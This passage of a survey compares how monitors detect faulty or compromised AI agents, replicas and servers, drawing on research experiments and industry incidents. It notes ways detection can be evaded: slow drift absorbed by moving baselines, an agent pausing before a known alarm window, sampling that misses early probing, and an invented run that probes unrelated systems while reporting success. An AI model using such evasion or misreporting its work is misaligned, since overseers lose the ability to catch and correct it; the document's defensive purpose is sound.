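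Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested monitors on an AI system that searches a company's documents for debts missing from its accounts. They generated a bundle of ten files, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements, for each of 120 fictional manufacturers. For 100 of these companies, they also made a second version of the bundle with one planted error. The system processed both the clean and altered bundles, for a total of 220 runs. The errors covered four levels of difficulty and five kinds, including wrong totals, mismatched quantities and dates that didn't fit the audit period.

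Eight monitors analysed measurements the system recorded while it worked, such as how completely it extracted the data and how long each stage took. Some compared each document with the others in its run, and some compared each run with the other 219 runs. Most of the statistical monitors flagged values more than two standard deviations from the mean.

The monitors fired in the same pattern on the 100 runs with planted errors as on their clean counterparts, so the alarms did not help identify which runs contained an error. Boston and colleagues attribute this to two defects that the system had from the start. The system read every document as an invoice, and the step meant to compare documents received nothing to compare. The first defect set off one monitor about 46 times in every run, clean or not, and that monitor produced 10,057 of the 10,453 findings.

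In this account, the existing defects masked the planted errors. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations, because the researchers didn't repeat it on a repaired system. The monitors measured how the system processed documents, not whether the amounts in them were right, so they might have missed a wrong total in a repaired system too. Boston and colleagues hypothesize that repairs would make such errors detectable.

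One monitor used a threshold of three standard deviations within groups of about ten documents. The maximum possible in a group of ten is 2.85, so the monitor could not have worked, and it recorded no findings.

The researchers also sorted the findings by severity, sending 10,210 (97.7%) to automated tracking and 243 to people. Of those 243, 220 came from a fault in the simulator, which counted hidden files created by macOS as documents that the AI system had failed to process. The other 23 came from a leave-one-out comparison of how completely each run extracted its data. The severity level depended on which monitor had fired, so the 97.7% mainly reflects how often the noisiest monitor fired and is not evidence that people received the right findings.

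### Monitors that learn what is normal

Monitors can also combine several metrics and learn their usual values from the data. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) reduces about 15 metrics to five scores for efficiency, robustness, safety, interaction with people and economic impact. The monitor compares each score with its own exponentially weighted moving average and checks all five together using the Mahalanobis distance.

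Shukla injected four kinds of anomaly into simulated multi-agent workflows: drift away from the assigned goal, unsafe or false output, negative user feedback and sudden cost increases. The table shows the results for goal drift, averaged over ten simulations.

| Monitor | Seconds to detection | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on each metric | 12.3 | 4.5% |
| Moving averages only | 9.8 | 2.8% |
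| Mahalanobis distance only | 10.1 | 3.1% |
| Moving averages and Mahalanobis distance | 5.6 | 0.9% |

The combined monitor was the fastest and the least prone to false alarms. Its false-positive rate was 0.9%, but when Shukla set the monitors to detect 95% of anomalies of all kinds, the rate was 7.5%, compared with 18.6% for fixed limits. The size of its speed advantage is uncertain. Shukla reports a range of 2.3 to 3.9 seconds over fixed limits across the anomaly types, but the paper's figures for goal drift differ by 6.7 seconds. An alarm from this monitor identifies which score moved, but not which agent was responsible.

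The monitor's moving baseline can also absorb misbehaviour. With Shukla's default setting of λ = 0.25, the gap between a score and its moving average shrinks by a quarter at each step after a lasting jump. After five steps, only 24% of the jump remains visible. If a score instead drifts by a constant amount g at each step, the gap never exceeds

g(1 − λ)/λ = 3g,

so a slow enough drift never triggers this alarm. The EWMA chart described earlier avoids the problem by comparing the moving average with a fixed baseline.

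But a fixed baseline can trigger alarms about harmless changes, as Cao, Deng and Kersting show in *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026). In their experiment, AI agents wrote programs to play video games, manage simulated servers or compile reports. Each finished program then ran without an AI model while the researchers changed its environment. In Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers, one change made the divers swim away from the submarine.

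A "unit" in this study is one frozen program under one such change, run for ten episodes, such as ten games. A unit is failing if the program's average score drops below half its original score. It counts as detected if a detector raises an alarm in at least five of the ten episodes.

In Seaquest, testing 40 programs under each of 25 changes gave 1,000 units, of which 295 were failing and 705 were still working. The researchers built a general monitor that learned the normal ranges of many statistics from 20 ordinary episodes of each program. Its structural statistics include how often each kind of object moves or disappears, and it also tracks the number of successful rescues.

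| Detector | Failing units with an alarm | Working units with an alarm | Unchanged episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural statistics alone | 94% | 71% | 2.6% |
| Success count alone | 65% | 10% | 0.9% |
| General monitor, using both | 97% | 73% | 3% |
| Monitor that the AI agent wrote on request | 75% | 8% | 1% |

The 94% detection rate and 2.6% false alarm rate make the monitor look better than it is, because the structural statistics also raised an alarm on 71% of the units in which the program coped with the change. About 277 alarms were for failures and 500 for harmless changes, so almost two in three were unnecessary. The 2.6% also refers to single episodes, not to units of ten. In an agent pool, where tools and tasks change every day, an operator would probably see many unnecessary alarms.

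Control charts did worse at finding the failures. A CUSUM detector on task progress missed 67% of the 295 failures, and an EWMA detector missed 46%. A simpler rule raised an alarm when an episode had fewer than half the program's usual number of successes. On the 168 failures of programs that contained their own checks, it missed 7%, and it raised alarms on 11% of working units. Its accuracy isn't surprising, because the rule is nearly the same as the study's definition of failure. The rule also works only when the software can observe the outcome. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the programs couldn't tell whether their reports were correct, and the general monitor missed 61% of the failures.

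The checks that the agents wrote into their own programs missed 52% of the same 168 Seaquest failures. One check tested whether the number of divers on board rose by one when the submarine reached a diver. When the divers swam away, the submarine never reached one. Rescues fell to zero, but the check never produced a result, so it raised no alarm. An error rate computed only over finished agent runs similarly misses failures that prevent a run from finishing.

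Cao and colleagues then told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that only a failed check would call it back to repair the program. The checks in its new Seaquest programs missed 6% of failures, compared with 69% under the standard instructions. All the new programs checked that rescues kept happening, which none of the standard ones did.

### Naming the compromised agents in a group

When agents exchange messages, one bad agent can mislead the others, and the operator needs to know which agent started the problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, planted attackers in groups of agents by changing their instructions, misusing their tools or inserting false information into their memory. Their detector treats the group as a graph, with agents as points and messages as links. A neural network trained on labelled attacks estimates the probability that each agent is compromised.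 After each round, the software blocks outgoing messages from agents it classifies as risky.

*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that doesn't need examples of attacks. It learns from normal conversations and copies with artificial noise added, then ranks agents by how little their messages resemble the other agents'. The researchers compared it with G-Safeguard in groups with exactly three compromised agents, and each detector always flagged three agents.

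The experiments measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen compromised agent gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 50%. In the main tests, G-Safeguard's AUC ranged from 94% to 100% and BlindGuard's from 60% to 94%. When the detectors were trained on attacks that changed instructions but tested on attacks that used false memories, G-Safeguard's AUC fell to between 60% and 64%, while BlindGuard's was 73% to 79%.

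Always flagging three agents makes detectors easy to compare, but it doesn't test whether they can detect if anything is wrong. In a group with no compromised agents, the same rule would flag three healthy ones every time.

An AUC that looks high in a small group is also much less useful in a large pool. With one bad instance among n, the expected number of healthy instances with higher risk scores is

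(1 − AUC) × (n − 1).

When a detector's AUC is 95%, an average of 0.35 good instances rank above the bad one in a group of eight, so the bad one usually ranks first. In a pool of 10,000, the average is about 500 at the same AUC, and an operator who investigated the top three would rarely find the bad one.

Later tests are more varied. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) compares a detector based on the models' internal activations with both earlier systems. It varies the share of compromised agents from 0 to 40% and measures false positives, but it mostly reports averages over that range. An operator looking for one bad agent in thousands would need the results at the low end. *SAIGuard* (2026) compares its method with six other detectors, including G-Safeguard. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that earlier graph-based detectors were designed for attacks and that their tests didn't focus on ordinary faults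 such as out-of-date information. An agent that unknowingly repeats an old price may look quite different from one trying to deceive the group.

### Tests for a changed model behind an interface

Sometimes the suspected fault is in the model itself, and the only evidence is its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether a commercial service runs the model it advertises or an altered version, such as one compressed to save computing power. The test compares the service's answers with the original model's, using the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions.

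With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected alterations that the researchers made themselves at a median rate of 77.4%. They then applied it to 31 endpoints offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers whose distribution differed from that of the original model. Such a difference does not necessarily mean that the answers are worse.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for continuous use, similar to the sequential tests described earlier. The auditor can choose how large a change to tolerate. The test detected changes in toxicity and translation quality using a few hundred examples.

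Both tests detect a change in every replica of a model much more easily than a change in one. If a fraction ε of the answers come from altered replicas, the discrepancy falls to ε times its full value, and the number of answers needed for the same detection rate grows roughly as 1/ε². With one altered replica in 50, the tests need 2,500 times as many answers, or about 25,000 per prompt instead of ten. The operator can avoid this dilution by testing each replica separately, which also identifies the altered one, but an outside customer usually can't choose which replica answers.

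### Small groups, chosen faults and fixed lifetimes

Researchers who plant faults know for certain which cases are bad, which they rarely know when they observe real pools. They can also compare several monitors on the same cases. But the results depend on which faults they choose. In Cao and colleagues' Seaquest experiment, the programs' own checks missed 39% of failures under changes the researchers wrote and 59% under changes written by AI sessions that hadn't seen the programs or their results. Some of that difference may be due to the particular changes, since five of the 25 changes caused 187 of the 295 failures. G-Safeguard's poor results on an unfamiliar attack also suggest that the choice of faults affects the results.

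Small experiments also can't measure the low false-alarm rates that a large pool requires. Boston and colleagues had 120 clean runs. Even if a monitor had raised no alarms on them, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 2.5%. In a pool with 960,000 runs a day, that would allow up to 24,000 false alarms.

The table shows which of these experiments varied the size of the group or the lifetime of its members.

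| Experiment | What an alarm identifies | Group size varied | Lifetime varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston and colleagues | A document, a run or a defect in the whole system | No | No |
| Shukla | One or more of five scores for a workflow | No | No |
| Cao and colleagues | A program that has left its normal range | No; each program has its own baseline | No |
| Wang and colleagues, G-Safeguard | Individual agents | Yes, from 20 to 80 | No |
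| Miao and colleagues, BlindGuard | Individual agents | Yes, 20 and 50 | No |

The results of both experiments that varied group size show how far the attack spread, but not how many attackers the detector found. Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on groups of eight agents, then used it on larger groups without retraining. After three rounds of conversation, it had reduced the share of agents behaving maliciously or wrongly from 26% to zero in a group of 20, from 51% to 12% in a group of 65, and from 23% to 2% in a group of 80. Its effectiveness did not decline steadily as group size increased. The figures don't show how many healthy agents G-Safeguard silenced, and silencing healthy agents could itself slow an attack.

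In the BlindGuard experiment, the attack's success rate after three rounds fell from 30% to 6% with 20 agents and from 21% to 4% with 50. If three agents were compromised in both cases, attackers made up 15% of the smaller group and 6% of the larger one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of group size from that of the proportion of attackers.

None of the five experiments measured how detection changes when instances end sooner or are replaced faster. The closest evidence comes from Cao and colleagues, who varied how much normal history their general monitor could learn from. With 20 reference episodes, it missed 3% of the Seaquest failures and raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged episodes. With five, both rates rose to 9%. The monitor still had ten full episodes of each failing program to examine, far more than many short agent runs would provide.

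## Finding one faulty server among many: evidence from running fleets

AI instances run on large fleets of servers, and companies that operate such fleets have long experience looking for one bad machine among thousands. Unlike most injected-fault experiments, their evidence comes from large pools and real faults, but it includes only the faults that someone eventually noticed.

### Comparing each server with its peers

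Envoy is an open-source program that distributes requests among a group of servers, which its documentation calls hosts. It can temporarily remove ("eject") a host that performs much worse than the rest. Envoy's *Outlier detection* describes several tests for this, including one based on success rates. With the default settings in Envoy's *Outlier detection (proto)*, the success-rate test works as follows:

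1. Every 10 seconds, calculate the share of each host's requests that succeeded.
2. Leave out any host that received fewer than 100 requests in that time.
3. If fewer than five hosts remain, stop.
4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the remaining success rates.
5. Eject any host whose success rate is more than 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, unless 10% of the hosts are already out of service.

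The first ejection lasts 30 seconds, and each one in a row after that lasts 30 seconds longer, up to five minutes. Here is an invented example with ten hosts.

| Host | Requests in 10 seconds | Success rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to H | 1,000 each | 99.3% to 99.7%, averaging 99.5% | Stay in service |
| I | 1,000 | 96.0% | Ejected |
| J | 60 | 95.0% | Not tested |

The nine hosts with enough requests have a mean success rate of 99.1% and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so the threshold is about 97.0%. Host J has the lowest success rate, but the test excludes it because it gets too few requests. Envoy also ejects a host after five server errors in a row, however little traffic it has. But if J fails 5% of its requests at random, it would need about 3.4 million requests on average to reach five consecutive failures, which would take six and a half days at its level of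 traffic.

The minimum is useful because a single failure in ten requests would give a healthy host a success rate of only 90%. But almost every AI agent would fall below the minimum. By the earlier estimate, each of Anthropic's internal agents makes about one decision every 80 seconds, so it would need more than two hours to make 100.

Several bad hosts can hide each other from this test, as bad agent runs can. Suppose a fraction f of the hosts share the same low success rate and the rest share the same high one. Each bad host is then

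√[(1 − f)/f]

standard deviations below the mean, which is more than 1.9 only if f is below about 22%. With one bad host in ten, the distance is 3.0 and Envoy ejects it. With three in ten, the distance is 1.5 and Envoy ejects none of them. If every host gets worse equally, the test finds nothing. Envoy can also eject any host that fails at least 85% of its requests, whatever the others do, but this rule is off by default.

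A threshold of 1.9 standard deviations would be far too sensitive for an alarm that people have to investigate. If success rates are normally distributed, about three healthy hosts in a pool of 100 will fall below it every 10 seconds. This is acceptable in Envoy because a mistaken ejection removes one host for only half a minute. Envoy's documentation recommends a separate log of ejections because the global statistics don't give operators enough information about which hosts were removed and why.

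Envoy can also send each host test requests, called active health checks. By default, a host that passes one returns to service immediately and its error counts reset to zero. This works badly if the host can pass a health check but can't handle real requests.

### Gray failure

Engineers call this kind of fault a gray failure. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), written by engineers at Microsoft and a university researcher, defines it as a problem that at least one program or person using the system observes but the system's own failure detector does not.

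| | Detector reports no problem | Detector reports a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Users notice no problem | Healthy system, or a fault with no effect yet | Early warning, or a false alarm |
| Users notice a problem | Gray failure | Ordinary failure, which operators can repair |

In one example from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, some virtual machines lost most of their network connection because of problems such as a driver bug. The software that restarts failed machines relied on heartbeats, short messages that a machine sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. The heartbeats travelled through another program on the same physical server instead of the broken connection, so the machines appeared healthy until customers complained. Counters inside one of the machines had recorded a drop in network traffic soon after the fault began, but the software didn't use them.

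Automatic repairs can make a gray failure worse. In another Azure incident, a storage server was running out of space, but a reporting bug kept this information from reaching the software that assigned new data. The software kept sending data to the server, which crashed, restarted and crashed again. Eventually a detector detected the repeated restarts and took the server out of service. Removing it put more load on the remaining servers, and some of them failed in the same way.

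One faulty component can also affect far more users than its share of the equipment suggests. If a request needs answers from m servers, and each answer takes a random path through one of n network switches, the chance that the request depends on a particular switch is

1 − [(n − 1)/n]ᵐ.

With 16 switches and 50 servers, a request has a 96% chance of crossing the faulty switch. A single switch that silently drops some data can therefore delay almost every request, even though the other 15 work perfectly. Adding more switches increases the chance that at least one of them is faulty.

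Huang and colleagues recommend measuring several aspects of a machine's health, not just whether it responds, and sending test traffic that resembles what users send. They also suggest combining observations from many users. When a virtual machine loses its disk, for example, the cause may be the machine, the network or the storage system, and the teams responsible may blame each other. Individual reports of these failures meant little, but Microsoft grouped them by network location and traced many of the failures to overloaded storage or restarting switches.

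Gray failures remain a problem in newer systems. Li and Huang (2024), in a talk also titled *Gray Failure*, attributed most major disruptions in cloud services to these subtle faults. *GUARD*, a paper on a monitoring system for AI training, reports that the usual health checks test whether a machine works correctly and often miss one that has become slow.

### Minder: one bad machine in a training job

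Training a large model requires thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation, to work together for weeks. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites a Meta report that hardware failed about every 2.78 hours when 16,000 GPUs were training a model. That is about one failure per GPU every five years.

A single slow machine can hold up a whole job because the machines repeatedly wait for one another's results. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a job on 128 machines at ByteDance in which an internal connection in one machine slowed down. Network traffic on all the machines fell from 6.5 to 4.9 gigabits per second. The pool's average clearly showed a problem, but engineers from several teams needed 40 minutes to find the machine responsible.

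Minder, the system that ByteDance built for such cases, looks for the machine that least resembles the others:

1. About every eight minutes, collect the last 15 minutes of measurements from every machine in the job, with one reading per second.
2. Start with the metric that best revealed past faults, and take short windows of readings from each machine, such as eight in a row.
3. Pass each window through a small neural network that has learned mostly from normal data and filters out brief fluctuations. The result for machine i is a list of numbers, vᵢ.
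4. Add up the distances between each machine's result and those of all the others: Dᵢ = Σⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖.
5. Standardize these totals. If the largest is above a threshold, that machine is a suspect.
6. Move the window forward by one second and repeat. If the same machine remains the suspect for four minutes, raise an alarm. If no machine does, try the next metric.

Minder needs several metrics because none of them reveals every fault. Memory errors, the most common type, affected processor use in 80% of cases. A slow internal connection never affected processor use, but it always produced a surge in network congestion signals. When Deng and colleagues added more GPU metrics, Minder detected more of the faults but raised more false alarms.

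By the time of the paper, Minder had monitored all of ByteDance's distributed training jobs for a year. The largest job used more than 1,000 machines and 10,000 GPUs. In a test on 150 real faults, Minder's precision was 0.904, so about one alarm in ten came when there was no fault. Its recall was 0.883, so it missed about 12% of the faults or blamed the wrong machine. A version that used the Mahalanobis distance had a precision of 0.788 and a recall of 0.767.

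Precision may be lower in daily use because most checks happen when nothing is wrong. Minder checks each job about 180 times a day, while the average job has about two faults a day. To keep its precision at 0.904, it could give a false alarm in only about one in 950 fault-free checks. The collection also included only cases in which engineers could confirm the faulty machine, and these may have been the easier ones.

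The average reaction time of 3.6 seconds that Deng and colleagues report covers only fetching and processing the data for one check. A fault must also last four minutes to be detected, and up to eight minutes may pass before the next check. The actual delay is therefore between four and 12 minutes. This is still a large improvement on manual diagnosis, which took more than half an hour on average and sometimes days.

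Minder works less well when many machines fail together. When a network switch restarts, it can disconnect 32 machines out of 600, and the effects spread to the rest of the job in less than a second. With one reading per second, Minder can hardly distinguish the machines that failed first. In a test with readings every millisecond, it identified two faulty connections among four machines. ByteDance has little need for this, because 99% of its faults involve a single machine and the switches have their own alarms.

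### Processors that compute wrong results

Minder can detect a faulty machine only if the fault slows it, stops it or otherwise changes its measurements. Some processors run at normal speed but occasionally produce a wrong answer without any error message, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes processor cores at Google that passed the manufacturer's tests but later developed such faults.

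SRE Weekly's *Issue #273* quotes the paper's estimate of a few such cores per several thousand machines. It also quotes a case in which one core encrypted data incorrectly and then made the matching mistake when decrypting it. The original data came back intact, so a test on that core alone would have passed, but decrypting the data on any other core produced nonsense.

Meta looks for silent errors in two ways, according to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*. It tests machines thoroughly when they are offline for maintenance and runs smaller tests while they are in use. The offline tests cover more kinds of error, but a machine can corrupt data for a long time between maintenance visits. The software company ZenML, in a summary of Meta's later work, puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices. At that rate, a training job with 16,000 GPUs would include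 about 16 faulty ones.

*SDCs in the Wild*, a 2026 study of 23 defective GPUs from a ByteDance training cluster, found that standard artificial tests failed to detect more than 60% of them. The errors often depended on the data a GPU was processing, so a device can pass a fixed set of test calculations every day and still corrupt a real job. Some GPUs developed errors only with age.

Researchers can measure the effect of a faulty machine by comparing it with a healthy one. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) ran the same training on healthy machines and on machines that a company's own checks had already identified as faulty. The software made the calculations exactly repeatable, so any difference in the results came from the hardware. Using this method all the time would take a lot of extra computing because the work has to be duplicated.

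Monitoring the loss, the average error in the model's predictions during training, takes fewer resources. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) injected errors like those caused by faulty hardware while training models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some errors caused sudden jumps in the loss, but others looked like ordinary numerical noise. Their detector instead checks for suspicious changes to the model's parameters and repeats the latest training step when it finds one.

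The size of a jump in the loss is a poor predictor of lasting damage. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) injected errors into different parts of small language models. Errors in many parts caused a large jump in the loss that faded as training continued. Errors in the calculations that determine how much attention the model gives each earlier word barely changed the loss at first, but left the largest difference at the end of training.

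For errors that remain visible, Xia and colleagues compare each worker (a process that trains on part of the data) with the others. All the workers have the same model parameters at any given step. The software measures how much the signal grows or shrinks as it passes through part of the network. If gᵣ is the logarithm of that change for worker r, its deviation is

eᵣ = gᵣ − median of gⱼ over all other workers j.

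The software makes a small correction to each worker's deviation for its usual level, then divides the result by the typical spread in recent steps to get a score. It finds the worker with the largest score, and if that score is above a threshold, the software repeats the step. The method combines the leave-one-out comparison and the median described earlier.

Errors in the attention calculations are harder to detect, so the software performs these calculations twice and compares the results. Together with a method for reducing the damage from errors in the training updates, these checks added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time in tests on models of about one billion parameters or fewer. But repeating a calculation is reliable only for catching temporary errors. A permanently defective chip, much like Google's faulty core, could produce the same error twice, and only a comparison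 with another chip would reveal it.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues) describes AEGIS, a system ByteDance uses to look for silent errors during training. AEGIS has two stages, a sensor and a verifier, and the paper draws on 35 million GPU-hours of training. Errors in inference, when a finished model answers requests, are less well documented. According to an NVIDIA talk listed under @Scale, *Silent errors in large scale LLM training*, the effects of silent errors on both training and inference are poorly understood. Inference also gives operators fewer chances to compare machines, because each server answers different requests.

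### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

A software fault can also make an AI service give worse answers while its servers appear to run normally. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Start | Effect | Models affected | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing | August 5 | Requests with short inputs went to servers set up for very long ones | Sonnet 4 | September 4 |
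| Corrupted output | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| Compiler bug | August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both) | The most probable next word sometimes disappeared from the choices | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

The routing fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. It affected a much smaller share of requests made through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

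The share of requests that were misrouted doesn't show how many people were affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many messages misrouted, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky": follow-up requests usually go to the server that handled the first one.

Suppose 2,000 users send 50 requests each, and 0.8% of the 100,000 requests go to the wrong servers. If the software routes every request independently, about 660 users will get at least one bad response, most of them only one. If it always sends each user to the same server, 16 users will get 50 bad responses each and everyone else will get none. A chart of affected requests would show 0.8% in both cases. Anthropic's routing was between these extremes, so some users had persistent trouble while others saw nothing wrong.

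Public notices gave even less detail. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes an announcement that "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests had been affected for almost a month, with the impact increasing from August 29. Readers could not tell from this how high the share rose or whether the same users were affected repeatedly.

### Why Anthropic took weeks to find them

Anthropic tested new versions with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released them to small groups first. It says its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

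A small fault can easily disappear in that noise. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 questions and the model normally answers 80% of them correctly. The number of correct answers varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 13. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong servers and all of those answers are wrong, the model loses only about six correct answers. If 16% go to the wrong servers and half of the answers that would have been correct are wrong, it loses 64, which would be hard to miss. Both figures assume that the questions follow the same route as users' requests. An evaluation that sends its questions directly to a correctly configured server would miss the routing fault.

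Ordinary server monitoring would probably not have helped much either. A misrouted request still produced an answer, so a success-rate test like Envoy's would have counted it as a success. In Huang and colleagues' terms, this was a gray failure, because users noticed it before Anthropic's own checks did. A quality score for each type of server might have shown the fault sooner, since all the misrouted requests went to the same type.

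User reports were also hard to interpret. The first ones, in early August, looked like normal variation in feedback. Later, the three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which made the problem look random. When complaints increased sharply on August 29, engineers didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's routing change.

Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when and how engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't look through recent conversations for the bad responses they needed to reproduce the faults. The rules also protect users from having their conversations read without good reason, and Anthropic did not propose to drop them.

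The compiler bug was difficult to reproduce even with an example. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, without knowing that it also hid a deeper bug. When they removed it in August 2025, a fast method for finding the most probable words began returning completely wrong results, but only for some model configurations and batch sizes. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on what other operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on.

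Anthropic replaced the fast method with an exact one, at a small loss of efficiency. It added tests for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that better distinguish a working version from a broken one. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, and to build tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. In the postmortem, Anthropic asks users to keep reporting problems, because reports of specific changes helped engineers isolate the faults.

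### Servers compared with agents

The methods in this section apply most directly to serving replicas, because these are servers. An operator can compare the error rates of replicas that run the same model, send them all the same test prompts, and replace any that give unusual results. Low traffic, silent errors and faults that affect every replica will cause the same difficulties as in any other fleet.

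Agent runs are harder to compare. Deng and colleagues suggest that Minder could monitor other kinds of work if the machines behave similarly and faults last long enough. Ten agents attempting the same task may behave similarly enough, but thousands of agents with different tasks don't, because the one with the most tool calls may simply have the hardest task. Faults in many runs are also too short. An agent can delete a folder in a few seconds, far less than the four minutes of unusual behaviour that Minder requires.

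False alarms also do more harm with agents than with servers. When Envoy ejects a healthy server, other servers take over its requests, and the ejected server returns 30 seconds later. Stopping an agent may waste hours of work and leave a task half finished. An operator of agents therefore can't copy a threshold that marks 3% of healthy members as outliers at every check.

A fault in a server is usually easier to confirm than a fault in an agent. Engineers can remove the machine, test it and compare its results with those of a healthy one, although the tests miss some defects. Reviewers have to judge whether an agent's action was within its task, and even careful reviewers may disagree. Replacing a defective machine also removes the fault, but another copy of the same model may have the same fault as the agent it replaces.

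Servers don't change their behaviour to avoid detection, but an agent could. Anthropic's compiler bug did depend on whether debugging tools were on, but only because the tools changed the calculation. An agent that learned that an alarm requires four minutes of continuous unusual activity could stop after three. ByteDance can publish Minder's settings without this risk, but an operator of agents has to consider whether the agents might read about their own monitor.

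The most serious difference between servers and AI instances may be how often several fail together. Minder performs well partly because 99% of ByteDance's faults involve only one machine, so it can reliably compare that machine with the others. Copies of one AI model have more ways to fail at once, which makes comparing an agent with its peers less reliable.

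## What dashboards and privacy-preserving summaries keep and discard

Comparing an agent run with its peers requires a record of each run, but most dashboards show only totals and rates. An operator can trace an odd total back to one run only if the software stored enough detail with each measurement and kept it. Run 9 in the earlier table of ten invented runs is a useful test case. It probed unrelated systems but reported success, and it made 58 tool calls in 41 minutes, while the other runs averaged about 20.

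### Why metrics leave out the instance identifier

Prometheus is a widely used open-source program for collecting metrics. Engineers attach labels to a metric to divide it into parts, such as tool calls by tool name. According to the documentation of Prometheus, every distinct combination of label values creates a new time series, which the server has to store separately. If a tool-call counter has labels for 20 tools, 5 model versions and 2 outcomes, the server may need

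20 × 5 × 2 = 200 series.

Adding another label for ten task types raises the number of combinations, called cardinality, to 2,000. According to another Prometheus guide, cardinality causes nearly all of the program's performance problems.

An instance identifier is a much worse label than a task type because it has no fixed set of values. If each run in the earlier pool of 960,000 runs a day uses five tools, the identifier creates at least 4.8 million new series a day, most of which stop changing within hours. *Use bounded labels*, a guide from the monitoring company Grafana Labs, therefore tells engineers never to use session, request or trace identifiers as labels. An August 2026 article from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Prometheus, gives the same advice for AI agents and warns that session identifiers can crash the metrics server.

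Labels can also give outsiders a way to overload the server. Cloudflare, which runs Prometheus at large scale, points out that if a label contains the address each visitor requests, anyone can create huge numbers of series by requesting random addresses. An agent pool could have a similar problem if the software uses task names chosen by the agents as labels. One agent stuck in a loop could then disrupt the monitoring of all the others by creating new task names.

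Without a run identifier in the tool-call counters, an operator can't separate run 9's 58 calls from the rest of the total. The operator can examine only the subgroups that the remaining labels distinguish. In the earlier example, where flags for web browsing quadrupled but the pool's total barely moved, the rise is visible only if the flag counter had a label for task type at the time, because adding the label later doesn't divide up the old data.

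An operator can still count extreme runs with one extra time series, however many runs there are. When a run ends, the software can compare its number of tool calls with a threshold and, if the number is higher, add one to a counter of unusually long runs and log the run's identifier.

### Microsoft's fleet view

Microsoft's Foundry Control Plane is a dashboard for companies that run many AI agents. Its overview shows error rates, health scores and the number of active agents, according to *Monitor agent health and performance across your fleet*. A user can select one agent to see its error rate over time, total runs and the amount of text it processed, and then open individual traces and logs.

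An "agent" here is a registered program that may have thousands of runs. If it has 5,000 runs a day and 100 of them fail, its error rate is 2%. Run 9 reported success, so it isn't counted as an error. Even if it had failed, the rate would be only 2.02%.

The overview may also leave out part of the fleet. Agents on resources without Application Insights, Microsoft's service for collecting logs and metrics, have no health metrics, cost data or traces, so a low error rate is evidence only about the agents that supply data. Users with different access rights see different agents, so two managers may see different totals on the same screen.

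### Which traces survive sampling

For the fleet view, agents must record their activity using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logs, metrics and traces. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to details such as the model and the amount of text it processed, so records from different software can be compared. In the system CNCF's article describes, a trace records each model call, tool call and handover to a subagent as a separate timed step, called a span. Subagents' spans appear under the run that launched them.

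Traces take up much more space than metrics, so operators often keep only a sample. In head sampling, the software decides at the start of a request or run whether to keep its trace, usually at random. If it keeps 1% of traces, run 9 has the same 1% chance of being kept as any other run, regardless of what it does later.

In tail sampling, the software holds all of a trace's spans until the run ends, then decides whether to keep the trace. It might keep every trace with an error, every trace longer than 30 minutes and 1% of the rest. Run 9 lasted 41 minutes, so this rule would save its trace. If it had done its probing in the first 12 minutes and then stopped, its trace would have had only a 1% chance of being kept.

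Tail sampling is harder to use with long runs. At two megabytes each, the unfinished traces of 30,000 runs take up 60 gigabytes of memory. The software may also be unable to tell whether a quiet agent has finished or is waiting for a person, so it has to decide whether to keep a trace after a fixed delay. If that delay is 30 seconds from the first span, a problem in the run's thirteenth minute comes too late to affect the decision.

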